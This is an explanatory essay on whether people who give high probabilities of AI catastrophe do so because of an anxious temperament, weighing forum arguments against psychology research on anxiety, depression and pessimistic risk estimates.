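# Do high AI risk estimates reflect an anxious temperament? Trait anxiety, catastrophizing and the judged probability of bad events

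## What is the claim that AI worry is a symptom of anxiety?

People with more symptoms of anxiety or depression tend to judge bad events more likely than other people do. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1980s, mostly by asking about ordinary misfortunes such as illness, accidents and rejection. More recently, some critics of AI risk, along with a few people who themselves worry about AI, have applied this idea to AI, suggesting that people who give a high probability to an AI catastrophe do so because of their temperament rather than the evidence.

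A person's P(doom), as it is informally called, is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* explains that someone whose P(doom) is 0.1 thinks this 10% likely. Some prominent people in the field give figures of about that size. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past cases, which is one reason the character of the person giving them attracts attention.

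### Who makes the claim

The bluntest version appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted arguments about AI risk. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* opens by asking what type of personality apocalypse stories attract. It likens seeing AI as a hidden enemy to paranoid personality disorder, and going over the worst case again and again to obsessive-compulsive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder, in which a person worries persistently about many things. It also describes a feedback loop in which the more someone dwells on the threat, the more real it seems. The post accepts worries about lost jobs, biased systems and military uses as reasonable, but concludes that extreme fears "may reveal more about human psychology than about AI itself".

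It contains no measurements, such as questionnaire scores or a comparison of worried people with unworried ones. It also relies on a separate argument, that most past predictions of technological doom did not come true. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether people who fear AI are anxious.

A more careful version of the claim came from a reader of a forecasting study in which two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, remained far apart after eight weeks. Their forecasts hardly differed for the years up to 2030 but differed widely for 2100. The reader inferred that the cause had to be something that held steady for weeks and affected the distant question but not the near ones. The reader suggested personality, and in particular two of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists often use to describe it. Neuroticism, the proneness to negative emotion, would act as "a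 global prior on danger", a standing assumption about whether the world is basically safe or fragile. Openness to experience would make a person readier to entertain strange and unsettling ideas. Both traits ought to matter most where facts are scarce, and a forecaster judging the chance of extinction by 2100 has little to go on beyond a general sense of how often "bizarre and horrible things" happen.

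The reader was proposing research to compare the two groups' personality scores. Only half of the proposal concerns anxiety. The reader also vaguely remembered a survey in which openness was the most extreme trait among effective altruists, who often give high estimates of AI risk.

Valentine (2025), who joined the LessWrong community in 2011, supposes in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that many very clever people carry distress from infancy, before they had words or a notion of separate objects. This distress colours how everything looks to them. On this account, such a person cries for help by describing the world as horrifying. Other people agree, which feels a little like comfort but isn't, so the next description has to be worse. Valentine's father thought, more simply, that people who cannot face their own deaths turn plausible problems into ends of the world, as they did with overpopulation,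 the Y2K computer bug and the Mayan calendar.

Yet Valentine thinks the concern about AI is real, and in the discussion under the post put the probability that it is all projection at "nonzero, but close to zero". Valentine argues that fear makes people exaggerate a real danger, and that frightened people cannot tell by introspection how much they are exaggerating. Valentine admits that this is hard to falsify and proposes checking in January 2028 whether the talk has grown more dire while the situation has not. One reader found the whole idea implausible, asking why childhood trauma would spoil the judgment of so many accomplished researchers on this subject but not on subjects where others can already check their results.

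Personal accounts of AI worry are mixed. One member of the community feared that the whole thing was "a form of group mental illness", in which people whose unhappy childhoods had taught them to distrust the assurances of the powerful reinforced one another's gloom. The same person added that acknowledging AI risk made more sense to them the calmer and more grounded they were, which is the opposite of what the fear would predict. Another writer's estimate of existential risk had risen to something like 60%, partly because of technical and political news but mainly because they felt "scared and powerless" every day. When a different essay told LessWrong readers that terror was driving their thinking, one replied that their own inner experience was "not even a little" like that, and that they still expected advanced AI to wipe out humanity. These accounts show that fear sometimes moves an estimate,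 but not how often.

### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the argument over whether AI worry is a symptom of anxiety reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were not developing AI responsibly, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts. He accused them of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg reports that the post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million.

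Of the hostile responses, *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) comes closest to a psychological diagnosis. Hamiel, who writes the technology blog Perilous Tech, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and described Coxon as "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Despite the psychiatric vocabulary, Hamiel blames films that make robot uprisings feel likely, closed circles in which people hear only from others who expect doom, audiences that reward alarm, and AI companies that profit from looking powerful. On that account, even a calm person exposed to these influences could form the same opinions.

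Other critics' remarks had even less to do with the claim about anxiety. The tech journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" (Fortune, 2026), but Lorenz meant the public's fear, not Coxon's. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a few weeks later LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". That is an accusation of false belief, and a person can hold a false belief without being anxious.

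### Money, status and group pressure

Many supposedly psychological explanations in this debate are about incentives. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that talk of extinction helps large companies burden their competitors with regulation, helps founders interest investors by suggesting that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot, and attracts attention to the speakers. He has watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise for them, and grow more alarmist. They then keep going because they want to stay consistent with what they have already said. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly treats AI doom as a story that the industry has imposed.

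These accounts do not require anyone to be anxious. The two kinds of charge can also be tested differently. If people exaggerate for gain, their public figures should be higher than their private ones and should shrink when the gain disappears. If people are anxious, they sincerely believe their figures and will keep believing them even when they lose by it. Coxon quit two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is evidence against the idea that he was talking up the company's value but does not answer a critic who thinks he was frightened.

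Group pressure is a separate explanation. Lichtenberg attributes the response to Coxon partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can influence calm people, and it can spread a true warning as readily as a false one.

### The basic terms

In everyday speech, people use "anxiety" for two things that psychologists distinguish. Trait anxiety, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, is a lasting disposition to feel anxious and to see situations as threatening. State anxiety is what a person feels at a given moment, and it rises and falls with circumstances. One writer preoccupied with AI described waking most mornings in February 2023 with a vague sense of doom, and wondered whether the cause was the speed of OpenAI's progress, all the posts about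 doom, the midwinter dark, or "my general tendency towards anxious thoughts and feelings", which is the only one of the four that describes trait anxiety.

A claim about temperament has to be about trait anxiety, because state anxiety may simply be a result of the news. Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people are now taking their worries about AI to therapists. Their worry about AI may well have come before their anxiety.

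Neuroticism is broader than either. It is the personality trait of being prone to negative emotions in general, including anxiety, so a study that measures neuroticism does not measure anxiety specifically.

Catastrophizing means imagining how a possible problem could lead to ever worse consequences and treating the worst as likely. A competent risk analyst also imagines ever worse consequences, but estimates how likely they are. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. The analyst multiplies these probabilities and gets about 17%. A person who catastrophizes finds each step easy to believe and ends up feeling nearly certain that the disaster will happen. An outsider who hears only the story, and not the probabilities, may be unable to tell the analyst from the person who catastrophizes.

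How likely an event is and how bad it would be are separate judgments, and psychologists call the second a cost estimate. Anxious people could differ from others on either. The argument about AI concerns likelihood, since few people on any side think extinction would be minor. Feeling is separate from both judgments, and apparently a person can hear or even give a 10% estimate without feeling very much. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Wiggins thinks most people would hold off on using it, yet comparable figures for AI cause far less alarm.

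A P(doom) also depends on what counts as doom and by when. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Hinton's is for catastrophe more loosely defined. Hamiel objects to a survey graph that combines extinction with human disempowerment, and concedes that his own figure for disempowerment is above zero.

People with more symptoms tend to judge bad events more likely and good events less likely, which clinical researchers call a probability bias. The name is unfortunate because a difference between groups does not by itself show which group is wrong. That requires checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. Checking this takes many events, but human extinction can happen only once and would leave no one to score the forecasts.

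Three pieces of arithmetic come up repeatedly in this research:

- A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities go together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common, so an *r* of 0.3 between anxiety and some estimate means that they share 9% of their variance.
- A standardised difference, written *d* or *g*, is the gap between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups. If *d* is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the lower group. If researchers drew one person at random from each group, the one from the lower group would still come out ahead more than a third of the time.
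- The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*). On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about as long as the step from 50% to 67%, roughly 0.7 in each case. That makes it useful for comparing people who disagree about very small probabilities with people who disagree about middling ones.

### The temperament argument

Some suggest that high estimates of AI risk come from anxious people and deserve less weight for that reason. We can test this suggestion against evidence by stating it as an argument with four premises.

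1. Anxious people give higher probabilities to bad events than other people do.
2. This extends to impersonal and unprecedented events, such as a catastrophe caused by AI.
3. The higher figures are less accurate.
4. People with high AI risk estimates are markedly more anxious than others, and this is why their estimates are high.

The critic then takes a further step and concludes that everyone else should discount those people's estimates.

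Each premise needs its own evidence. If anxious patients overestimated their own chance of a car crash, that would be good evidence that anxious people give higher probabilities to bad events. It would not show whether the same patients give unusual estimates for a pandemic in another country, let alone for a kind of machine that nobody has yet built. A higher estimate is also not necessarily less accurate. If anxious people say 20%, calm people say 5%, and the event happens 20% of the time, the calm people are underestimating the risk.

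The premise about people with high AI risk estimates needs the most evidence. A critic has to show that these people are much more anxious than everyone else, since a slight difference could not explain much. The critic also has to show that the anxiety caused the high estimates. Someone convinced by an argument that AI might kill their children would probably score higher on a worry questionnaire afterwards, and a survey taken on a single day could not distinguish that person from someone who had been anxious since school.

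Philosophers call the further step a debunking argument. It holds that a belief loses support because of how it was caused, without direct evidence that the belief is false. Versions differ in how far they discount the belief. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* comes close to dismissing the fear of extinction altogether, whereas Valentine wants people to suspect that things are "probably not as dire" as they seem, which might mean taking a few points off an estimate. Ng is interested in why people say alarming things about AI, but he mostly doesn't make this argument. He writes in The Batch that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he would rather argue about the policies.

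## How much higher are anxious and depressed people's estimates of bad events?

In 1983 the psychologists Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and a control group to judge how likely good and bad events were. Stöber (1997), in *Trait Anxiety and Pessimistic Appraisal of Risk and Chance*, describes one of the bad events, in which you ask a bus conductor to change a £5 note and he is rude to you. Each event appeared in two versions, one about the person answering and one about somebody they didn't know. People answered on a scale from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely".

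Both groups of patients rated the bad events as more likely than the control group did, but the groups did not differ significantly on the good events. The gap was widest when people rated how likely the bad events were to happen to them. The control group thought these events were about as likely to happen to themselves as to someone else, while the patients thought they were more likely to happen to themselves. The patients also thought the events would be worse if they did happen. The depressed patients gave higher ratings than the anxious ones for both likelihood and severity, so even in this first study it was somewhat unclear how much of the effect was due to anxiety.

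Stöber saw a weakness in comparing patients with other people. Patients spend time in hospitals and therapy sessions, where they talk about things that have gone wrong, and this alone could make bad events come to mind more easily. Butler and Mathews avoided that problem in their next study by recruiting students.

### Students before an examination

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, Butler and Mathews (1987) followed 57 Oxford undergraduates, 31 with major examinations coming up and 26 with none. The examinations usually consisted of about eight three-hour papers and alone decided the students' grades. Everyone filled in the questionnaires four weeks before the examinations and again the day before. Twenty of the examinees filled them in a third time a week afterwards, before they knew their results.

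The students answered the question "How likely is it that...?" for 48 events, using a nine-point scale. Two-thirds of the events were about the examination, such as the examiners marking unusually harshly, and the rest were about other parts of student life, such as accidentally damaging a borrowed tape recorder. Half of all the events involved the student giving the rating, and half involved someone else, such as a fellow candidate called Sam. Butler and Mathews measured trait anxiety once and state anxiety each time.

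The candidates' average state anxiety, on a questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, rose from 37 four weeks before the examination to 48.5 the day before, while the other students stayed at about 35. A week after the examination, the candidates' anxiety had returned to its starting level. Their ratings of how likely bad events were, relative to the other students' ratings, rose and fell with their anxiety. The day before the examination, the candidates also rated their own examination troubles as more likely than other kinds of misfortune, while the other students did not.

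Trait anxiety had a broader effect. Students with high trait anxiety tended to think bad events more likely to happen to them, and good events less likely, than students with low trait anxiety. This was true whether or not they had an examination coming up, and whether or not the event was related to examinations. However, ratings of what would happen to Sam and other people hardly varied with trait anxiety. An AI catastrophe would also affect Sam and other people, so it is unclear whether this result applies to it.

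Butler and Mathews concluded that passing anxiety mostly raises the judged risk of whatever the person is currently anxious about, while lasting anxiety goes with higher estimates for a wide range of personal misfortunes. The temperament argument depends on the effect of lasting anxiety, but the evidence for the distinction is weaker than their conclusion suggests. When Butler and Mathews grouped the students by state anxiety instead of trait anxiety, they found the same gap between ratings for oneself and for others. Stöber notes that questionnaires for the two kinds of anxiety can correlate as highly as 0.70, which makes their effects easy to confuse. The rise in the candidates' own ratings was also not statistically significant when Butler and Mathews tested it without the comparison group.

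Eleven years later, Chen and Craske (1998) tested the idea again in *Risk Perceptions and Interpretations of Ambiguity Related to Anxiety*, with 52 first-year students in Los Angeles. They asked only about things that a student's past performance could not affect, such as whether the professor would put trick questions on the exam. Students whose anxiety rose most between the week before the exam and the end of it also became more pessimistic about the next one. After adjusting for each student's starting point, changes in anxiety accounted for 14% of the variance in later risk ratings, and also adjusting for trait anxiety and chronic worry did not change that figure. The link was gone a week later, when the students had their grades.

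Estimates collected on a single day therefore reflect passing anxiety as well as the lasting kind. Stöber tried to separate the two in experiments with 68 students and then 60. The students listened to nine minutes of either Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, to make them anxious, or a calm piece by Fauré. The Stravinsky group became more anxious for a while, but their appraisals of risk were no different from the Fauré group's in either study. In both studies, students with higher trait anxiety made more pessimistic appraisals. However, the music had only a moderate effect on mood, which had worn off by the end of the task, so the anxiety caused by a real examination may well affect appraisals of risk even though the music did not.

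### The most recent figures

Researchers have mostly written a new questionnaire for each project, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026) set out to build a standard one. They asked 228 students at Sabanci University in Istanbul about 127 events and kept the 12 good and 12 bad events that worked best. They then tested these 24 on 170 other students, most of whom answered again about four weeks later.

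The students rated each event on seven steps, from "Would never happen to me" through "Might happen, might not" to "Would definitely happen to me". The bad events included "People will find you boring" and "You will fall badly behind in your work". The good ones included "Tomorrow will be a wonderful day for you" and "You will have a wonderful 90th birthday". The students also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory and the Beck Anxiety Inventory, two widely used symptom questionnaires. Booth and colleagues calculated each student's bias index by subtracting the average rating of the good events from the average rating of the bad ones. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

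| What the students rated | Correlation with depressive symptoms | Correlation with anxious symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad events, study 1 | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.71) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) |
| Good events, study 1 | −0.55 (−0.63 to −0.45) | −0.26 (−0.38 to −0.14) |
| Bias index, study 1 | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.73) | 0.44 (0.33 to 0.54) |
| Bias index, study 2 | 0.59 (0.48 to 0.68) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.46) |
| Bias index, study 2, about four weeks later | 0.51 (0.36 to 0.63) | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.44) |

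These correlations are large by the standards of personality research, especially those with depression, but the differences in people's actual answers look more modest. In study 1, the average rating of a bad event was 4.2 out of 7, just above "Might happen, might not", and students typically differed from that average by about 0.9 of a step. At a correlation of 0.52, students whose anxious symptoms were one standard deviation above average would, on average, rate bad events about 0.45 of a step higher, which is less than half the distance from "Might happen, might not" to "Might happen to me".

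The figures from study 1 are also probably too high. Booth and colleagues chose the 24 events partly because ratings of them correlated clearly with symptoms and mood, and then calculated the correlations in the table from the same students. Among 127 possible events, some will correlate well with symptoms by chance, and those were more likely to be chosen. Study 2 doesn't have this problem because it used new students. Its correlation between the index and anxious symptoms was 0.34, down from 0.44 in study 1, though with samples of this size some of the drop could also be chance.

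All the measures were self-reports, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that this might exaggerate the correlations. Someone inclined to choose gloomier answers will do so on every questionnaire. On the other hand, no questionnaire is perfectly reliable, and random error in either measure makes a correlation look smaller than it is. The standard correction for this error, using the reliabilities that Booth and colleagues report, would raise the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.38.

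Students' scores on the index were very stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two tests about four weeks apart. If personality explains a disagreement between AI forecasters, the cause has to hold steady for weeks, as this kind of pessimism does. But the two Beck inventories cover only the last week or two, so the correlations in the table are with recent symptoms, not trait anxiety. In Stöber's two studies, the correlations with trait anxiety were 0.25 and 0.38. Booth and colleagues say that in their own research they routinely find correlations of 0.30 or more for anxious symptoms and 0.40 or more for depressive ones. So 0.3 seems a fair working figure for anxiety.

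### When the event is also a symptom

Some of the events on Booth and colleagues' list are hard to tell apart from the symptoms they are supposed to correlate with. Three of the 12 bad events are feeling stupid while talking to others, feeling flustered in front of others, and feeling inferior to others. Two more are "You will go crazy" and "Your mind will stop functioning normally". A depressed person who feels inferior to others most days has good reason to expect to feel that way again, so giving that event a high rating is close to reporting a symptom. Correlating the rating with a symptom questionnaire then partly measures the same thing twice. The good events have the same problem. For example, "You will have lots of energy and enthusiasm" is nearly the opposite of fatigue, a symptom of depression.

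The overlap is probably greater for depression than for anxiety. The Beck Anxiety Inventory mainly covers bodily symptoms such as trembling and a pounding heart, which have little to do with whether people will find you boring, although one item covers fear of the worst happening. So some of the difference between 0.59 for depression and 0.34 for anxiety may come from the wording of the questionnaires.

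Booth and colleagues held constant the students' scores on separate questionnaires for hopelessness and optimism, and the bias index still correlated 0.32 with depressive symptoms. This is good evidence that the index measures something those questionnaires miss, but that could be the overlap between the index and the depression inventory. A student who constantly feels inferior would score high on both, however hopeful they were about life in general.

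Events that nobody could mistake for a symptom are more informative. Stöber's students filled two gaps in each of 20 short stories about things that might happen to a student in Berlin. In one, the narrator is too tired to carry a bicycle upstairs and locks it in the yard, where somebody tries to steal it and damages it. The students chose how badly the bicycle was damaged, from "a little" to "very much", and how often something like this had happened before, from "once" to "quite often". They believed they were helping to prepare texts for a study of creativity and memory, and they saw the trait anxiety questionnaire only after finishing the stories.

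The correlations of 0.25 and 0.38 come from this task. A damaged bicycle isn't a symptom of anxiety or depression, and the students had no obvious reason to match their answers to a questionnaire they hadn't yet seen. However, Stöber's score adds how likely the events seemed to how much they mattered, so it isn't a pure measure of judged probability. Butler and Mathews' questions about severe examiners and Chen and Craske's about trick questions also avoid the overlap with symptoms, and in both studies the more anxious students were more pessimistic at some point. The overlap probably explains part of the very high correlations in Booth and colleagues' first study, but a correlation of about 0.3 doesn't seem to depend on it.

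Another limitation of the list for anyone interested in AI is that none of its 12 bad events is an accident, a crime, a bodily illness or a disaster. The original 127 events included injuries and crimes, but the social embarrassments performed best, and Booth and colleagues had to keep many of them. When they analysed all 86 of the original bad events, a single general tendency to pessimism accounted for only 19% of the variance in the ratings. Social misfortunes, physical injury and illness, and incompetence formed partly separate groups, so someone who expects social misfortunes does not necessarily expect to be injured.

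### Reading threats into ambiguous situations

Psychologists have done far more research on a related tendency called interpretation bias, the habit of reading an ambiguous situation as threatening. Chen and Craske, for example, asked their students to imagine getting a phone message from a teaching assistant two days after a big exam. The students ranked three explanations by likelihood, and the only threatening one was that they had done so badly that the assistant wanted to discuss it.

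*Interpretation Biases in Anxiety*, a meta-analysis in *Clinical Psychological Science*, pools 1,450 comparisons from 295 samples. It uses a three-level model because results from the same sample tend to resemble each other. The overall standardised difference was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.52). The difference was about the same for young people and adults, for different anxiety disorders, and for patients and people with milder symptoms. It was larger when the material was verbal, negative, or related to the person's disorder.

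A difference of 0.48 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. The effect is well established, but the groups overlap a great deal.

This figure rests on much more data, but deciding what a phone message means is a different task from judging how often something happens, and the two do not always change together. Between the week before the exam and the moment it ended, Chen and Craske's students became more pessimistic about the next exam as their anxiety rose, but changes in anxiety explained essentially none of the change in how they read ambiguous situations. After the grades came out, the pattern was roughly the reverse. The meta-analysis makes it more believable that anxious people lean towards threat in general and suggests that the lean is moderate, but it does not show how much higher their probability estimates are.

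### Does the difference survive when people answer in numbers?

Not every study has found that anxious people give higher estimates. *Risk perception by patients with anxiety disorders* (Nesse and Klaas, 1994) compared patients with people who were not anxious. According to *What's the Risk?* (Hengen and Alpers, 2019), this relatively small questionnaire study covered a variety of risks and found that the patients' estimates were no more distorted than the other group's. Both groups overestimated rare risks and underestimated common ones.

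One possible reason bears directly on P(doom). Booth and colleagues deliberately left numbers off their answer scale because they believe numbers weaken the effect. They read Nesse and Klaas, and a 2007 study by Mitte, *Anxiety and risky decision-making*, as showing that the difference shrinks when people have to choose an answer like "75% chance of happening" instead of one like "quite likely to happen". They suggest that numbers may lead people to think more analytically and mathematically.

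Some of the probability bias found in studies with verbal scales may instead reflect differences in how bad people think the events would be, or in how they use words. Suppose two students each think they have a 10% chance of failing an exam, but one dreads failing far more. Both would say 10% if asked for a number, but the one who dreads failing might say "quite likely" if asked for a word, because a 10% chance of something terrible feels like a lot. On a verbal scale, the students would seem to disagree about the probability when they only disagree about how bad failure would be.

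However, the use of percentages may not explain Nesse and Klaas's own result. Hengen and Alpers used a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in their survey, and they say they based it on Nesse and Klaas's questionnaire. If the patients in 1994 answered on a similar scale, percentages can't be the whole reason they gave ordinary answers.

Hengen and Alpers propose a different reason, which is that the 1994 questionnaire mixed up the chance of meeting a feared thing with the chance of being harmed by it. In their survey of 630 people, mostly recruited through universities in German-speaking countries, those who feared spiders or snakes did not think they were especially likely to encounter one, but they did expect the encounter to go worse. A questionnaire that combines the two judgments could hide a real difference in expected harm, because fearful people judge the chance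 of an encounter much as others do.

The 1994 study may also have been too small to detect a difference. A study needs about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.48, and more if the true difference is smaller. One null result from a small sample is weak evidence that there is no effect, though it is better evidence against a very large one.

Correlations from verbal scales probably overstate how much anxiety affects a person's P(doom), because a P(doom) has to be a number. How much they overstate it depends on how the person arrives at that number. In *Trait-anxiety and belief updating*, Solovey, Usaj and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and graduates in Buenos Aires questions such as "What is the probability that you will be mugged?" and gave them five seconds to answer. Participants might have had some idea of the real mugging rate,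 which the researchers took from public statistics, but there is no such rate for AI extinction. Someone who has no model of the risk may simply feel that it is "quite likely" and then pick a percentage to match, in which case having to answer in numbers does little to limit the effect of anxiety. A person who estimates several stages separately and multiplies the probabilities has more chances to think analytically, though they still have to judge each stage.

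### How strong is a correlation of 0.3?

Suppose trait anxiety has a correlation of 0.3 with people's estimates of how likely bad events are, and the correlation is just as strong when they give those estimates as numbers. Anxiety and the estimates would then share 9% of their variance. The other 91% of the variance in estimates would reflect other things, such as what people know, what has happened to them, how they use the scale, and error.

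Another way to see the size of the effect is to pick two people at random and ask how often the more anxious one gives the higher estimate. If anxiety made no difference, the answer would be 50%. When both quantities follow bell curves, the gap between two people in anxiety and the gap between them in their estimates have the same correlation, *r*, as the quantities themselves. The chance that both gaps point the same way is

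$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi},$$

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. For *r* = 0.3 this comes to about 60%. In four pairs out of ten, the calmer person gives the higher estimate. Even the correlation of 0.52 from Booth and colleagues' first study would raise the figure only to about 67%.

Very anxious people differ more from the average, but not all of them give high estimates. At a correlation of 0.3, about a quarter of people whose trait anxiety is two standard deviations above the mean (roughly the top 2% of the population) would still give lower estimates than the average person.

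Critics of AI worry usually reason in the other direction and infer anxiety from a high estimate. The same correlation gives a rough idea of how often they would be right. Among the tenth of people with the highest estimates, about 70% would be more anxious than average, compared with half of people in general. About 30% would be at least one standard deviation more anxious than average, compared with 16% of people in general. A critic who guessed that someone was this anxious, knowing only that their estimate was in the top tenth, would be wrong about seven times out of ten.

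## Does the effect belong to anxiety, and does it reach beyond a person's own fears?

A critic who guesses from someone's high P(doom) that they are anxious is relying on a correlation of about 0.3, which comes from questions about exams, embarrassments and damaged bicycles. Some of that correlation may be due to depression, since anxious people are often depressed as well. Anxious people might also give high estimates only for the particular things they fear, or only for misfortunes that would happen to them personally. The correlation would then be a poor guide to their estimates of human extinction.

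### Anxiety or depression?

*Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events* (Booth and Sharma, 2020) covers four studies with a total of 857 students at the University of Kent. The students rated how likely 20 good and 20 bad events were to happen to them, on the same seven-step verbal scale that Booth's group later used in Istanbul. They also filled in the Beck Depression Inventory and a questionnaire about how often signs of anxiety, such as nervousness and a feeling of choking, bothered them day to day. The two scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

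With that much overlap, anxiety could correlate with pessimistic estimates simply because anxious students were also depressed. A partial correlation helps to separate the two. Roughly, it is the correlation that would remain between anxiety and the estimates among people who were equally depressed:

$$r_{AE\cdot D} = \frac{r_{AE} - r_{AD}\,r_{DE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AD}^2)(1-r_{DE}^2)}}$$

Here *A* is anxiety, *D* is depression and *E* is the estimate. Putting Booth and Sharma's published correlations for bad events into this formula gives these results.

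| Study | Anxious symptoms | Anxious symptoms, depression held constant | Depressive symptoms | Depressive symptoms, anxiety held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

So anxiety seems to be related to estimates of bad events even with depression held constant, but the correlation averages about 0.17, less than half the raw correlation. With depression held constant, anxiety's correlation with estimates of good events is close to zero (−0.12 to 0.03), whereas depression's is −0.25 to −0.38 with anxiety held constant. In these students, depression went with expecting more bad events and fewer good ones, while anxiety went only with expecting more bad events.

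This calculation may slightly understate anxiety's effect. If a single disposition makes people both anxious and depressed, holding depression constant also removes part of that disposition's effect, and that disposition may be what critics mean by an anxious temperament.

In *Probability, cost, and interpretation biases' relationships with depressive and anxious symptom severity*, Booth, Mackintosh and Hasşerbetçi (2024) tested whether repetitive negative thinking, which anxious and depressed people share, could account for the link between symptoms and pessimistic judgments. Such thinking includes worry and rumination, the habit of going over the same unhappy thoughts. They ran three studies in two languages and found that it could account for the link between symptoms and judgments of how bad events would be. However, the tendency to judge bad events as likely was still directly linked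 to depressive symptoms in all three studies and to anxious symptoms in two of them.

In 2026, citing that paper and two others, Booth and colleagues wrote that the relationship with anxiety "seems to be indirect". Taken alone, the 2024 results are more mixed. If the link is indirect, anxious people give higher estimates because of something that often accompanies anxiety, such as constant worrying, and an anxious person without that habit would give fairly ordinary estimates. Because these were questionnaire studies, they can't show whether worrying raises people's estimates or expecting more misfortunes gives people more to worry about.

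Booth and Sharma were mainly interested in another trait, attentional control, meaning how well people can concentrate and ignore distractions. Students who reported poor attentional control were more pessimistic, with an average correlation of −0.38 between attentional control and the bias index across the four studies. The link weakened but did not disappear when Booth and Sharma held trait anxiety and depression constant. On this evidence, guessing that people with a high P(doom) are easily distracted would be about as reasonable as guessing that they are anxious.

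### What the trait anxiety questionnaire measures

The most cited questionnaire for trait anxiety is the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, or STAI-T. According to *What Lies Beneath Trait-Anxiety?*, statistical analyses divide the questionnaire's 20 items into seven about anxiety, such as feeling nervous and restless, and 13 about depression, such as feeling like a failure.

A series of meta-analyses published around 2020 combined 388 studies with 31,021 participants. Scores on the STAI-T, which is meant to measure anxiety, correlated at roughly 0.6 with both the severity of anxiety and the severity of depression. People with depressive disorders scored higher than people with anxiety disorders by a standardised difference of 0.27, which places the average depressed patient above about 61% of anxious patients.

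The meta-analysts proposed treating the STAI-T as a measure of negative feeling in general. Some psychologists have already adopted the proposal. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* (2025), for example, calls what the STAI-T measures "nonspecific negative affectivity". Tindall, Curtis and Locke (2021), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Invariance of the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic*, tested a newer questionnaire on 1,064 people and found that it separated anxiety from depression better than the STAI did. Its questions about bodily anxiety overlapped least with depression.

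When researchers find that people with high STAI-T scores give higher estimates of bad events, "people prone to negative feelings" is a safer description of them than "anxious people". That is close to the definition of neuroticism, and a critic who attributes high AI risk estimates to temperament could restate the argument in those terms. But the restated argument also covers gloomy people, and it predicts that someone whose AI estimates come from general gloom should also expect little good from AI. A person who thinks AI will probably either cure most diseases or kill everyone does not fit that description very well, although they might still be anxious in the narrower sense.

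### Fears that stay close to home

The other question is whether anxious people give higher estimates for everything or only for what they fear. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, compared 43 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, 29 patients with other anxiety disorders and 35 people who were not patients. The patients with post-traumatic stress disorder had lived through serious traffic accidents, torture or assaults. Everyone rated the likelihood of 20 events from 0 to 100, with four events in each of five groups: accidents, violence, sad life events such as a friend dying, world events such as a famine in a third world country, and daily hassles such as getting caught in the rain.

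The patients with post-traumatic stress disorder rated accidents and violence as more likely than the non-patients did. Their ratings averaged 37 for the kind of trauma they had been through and 30 for the other kind. Patients with other anxiety disorders, who were about as anxious and depressed as those with PTSD, averaged 24 for both kinds. The three groups' estimates did not differ significantly for sad life events, world events or daily hassles. Everyone gave estimates as numbers, so the difference for traumatic events shows that the effect doesn't always depend on a verbal scale.

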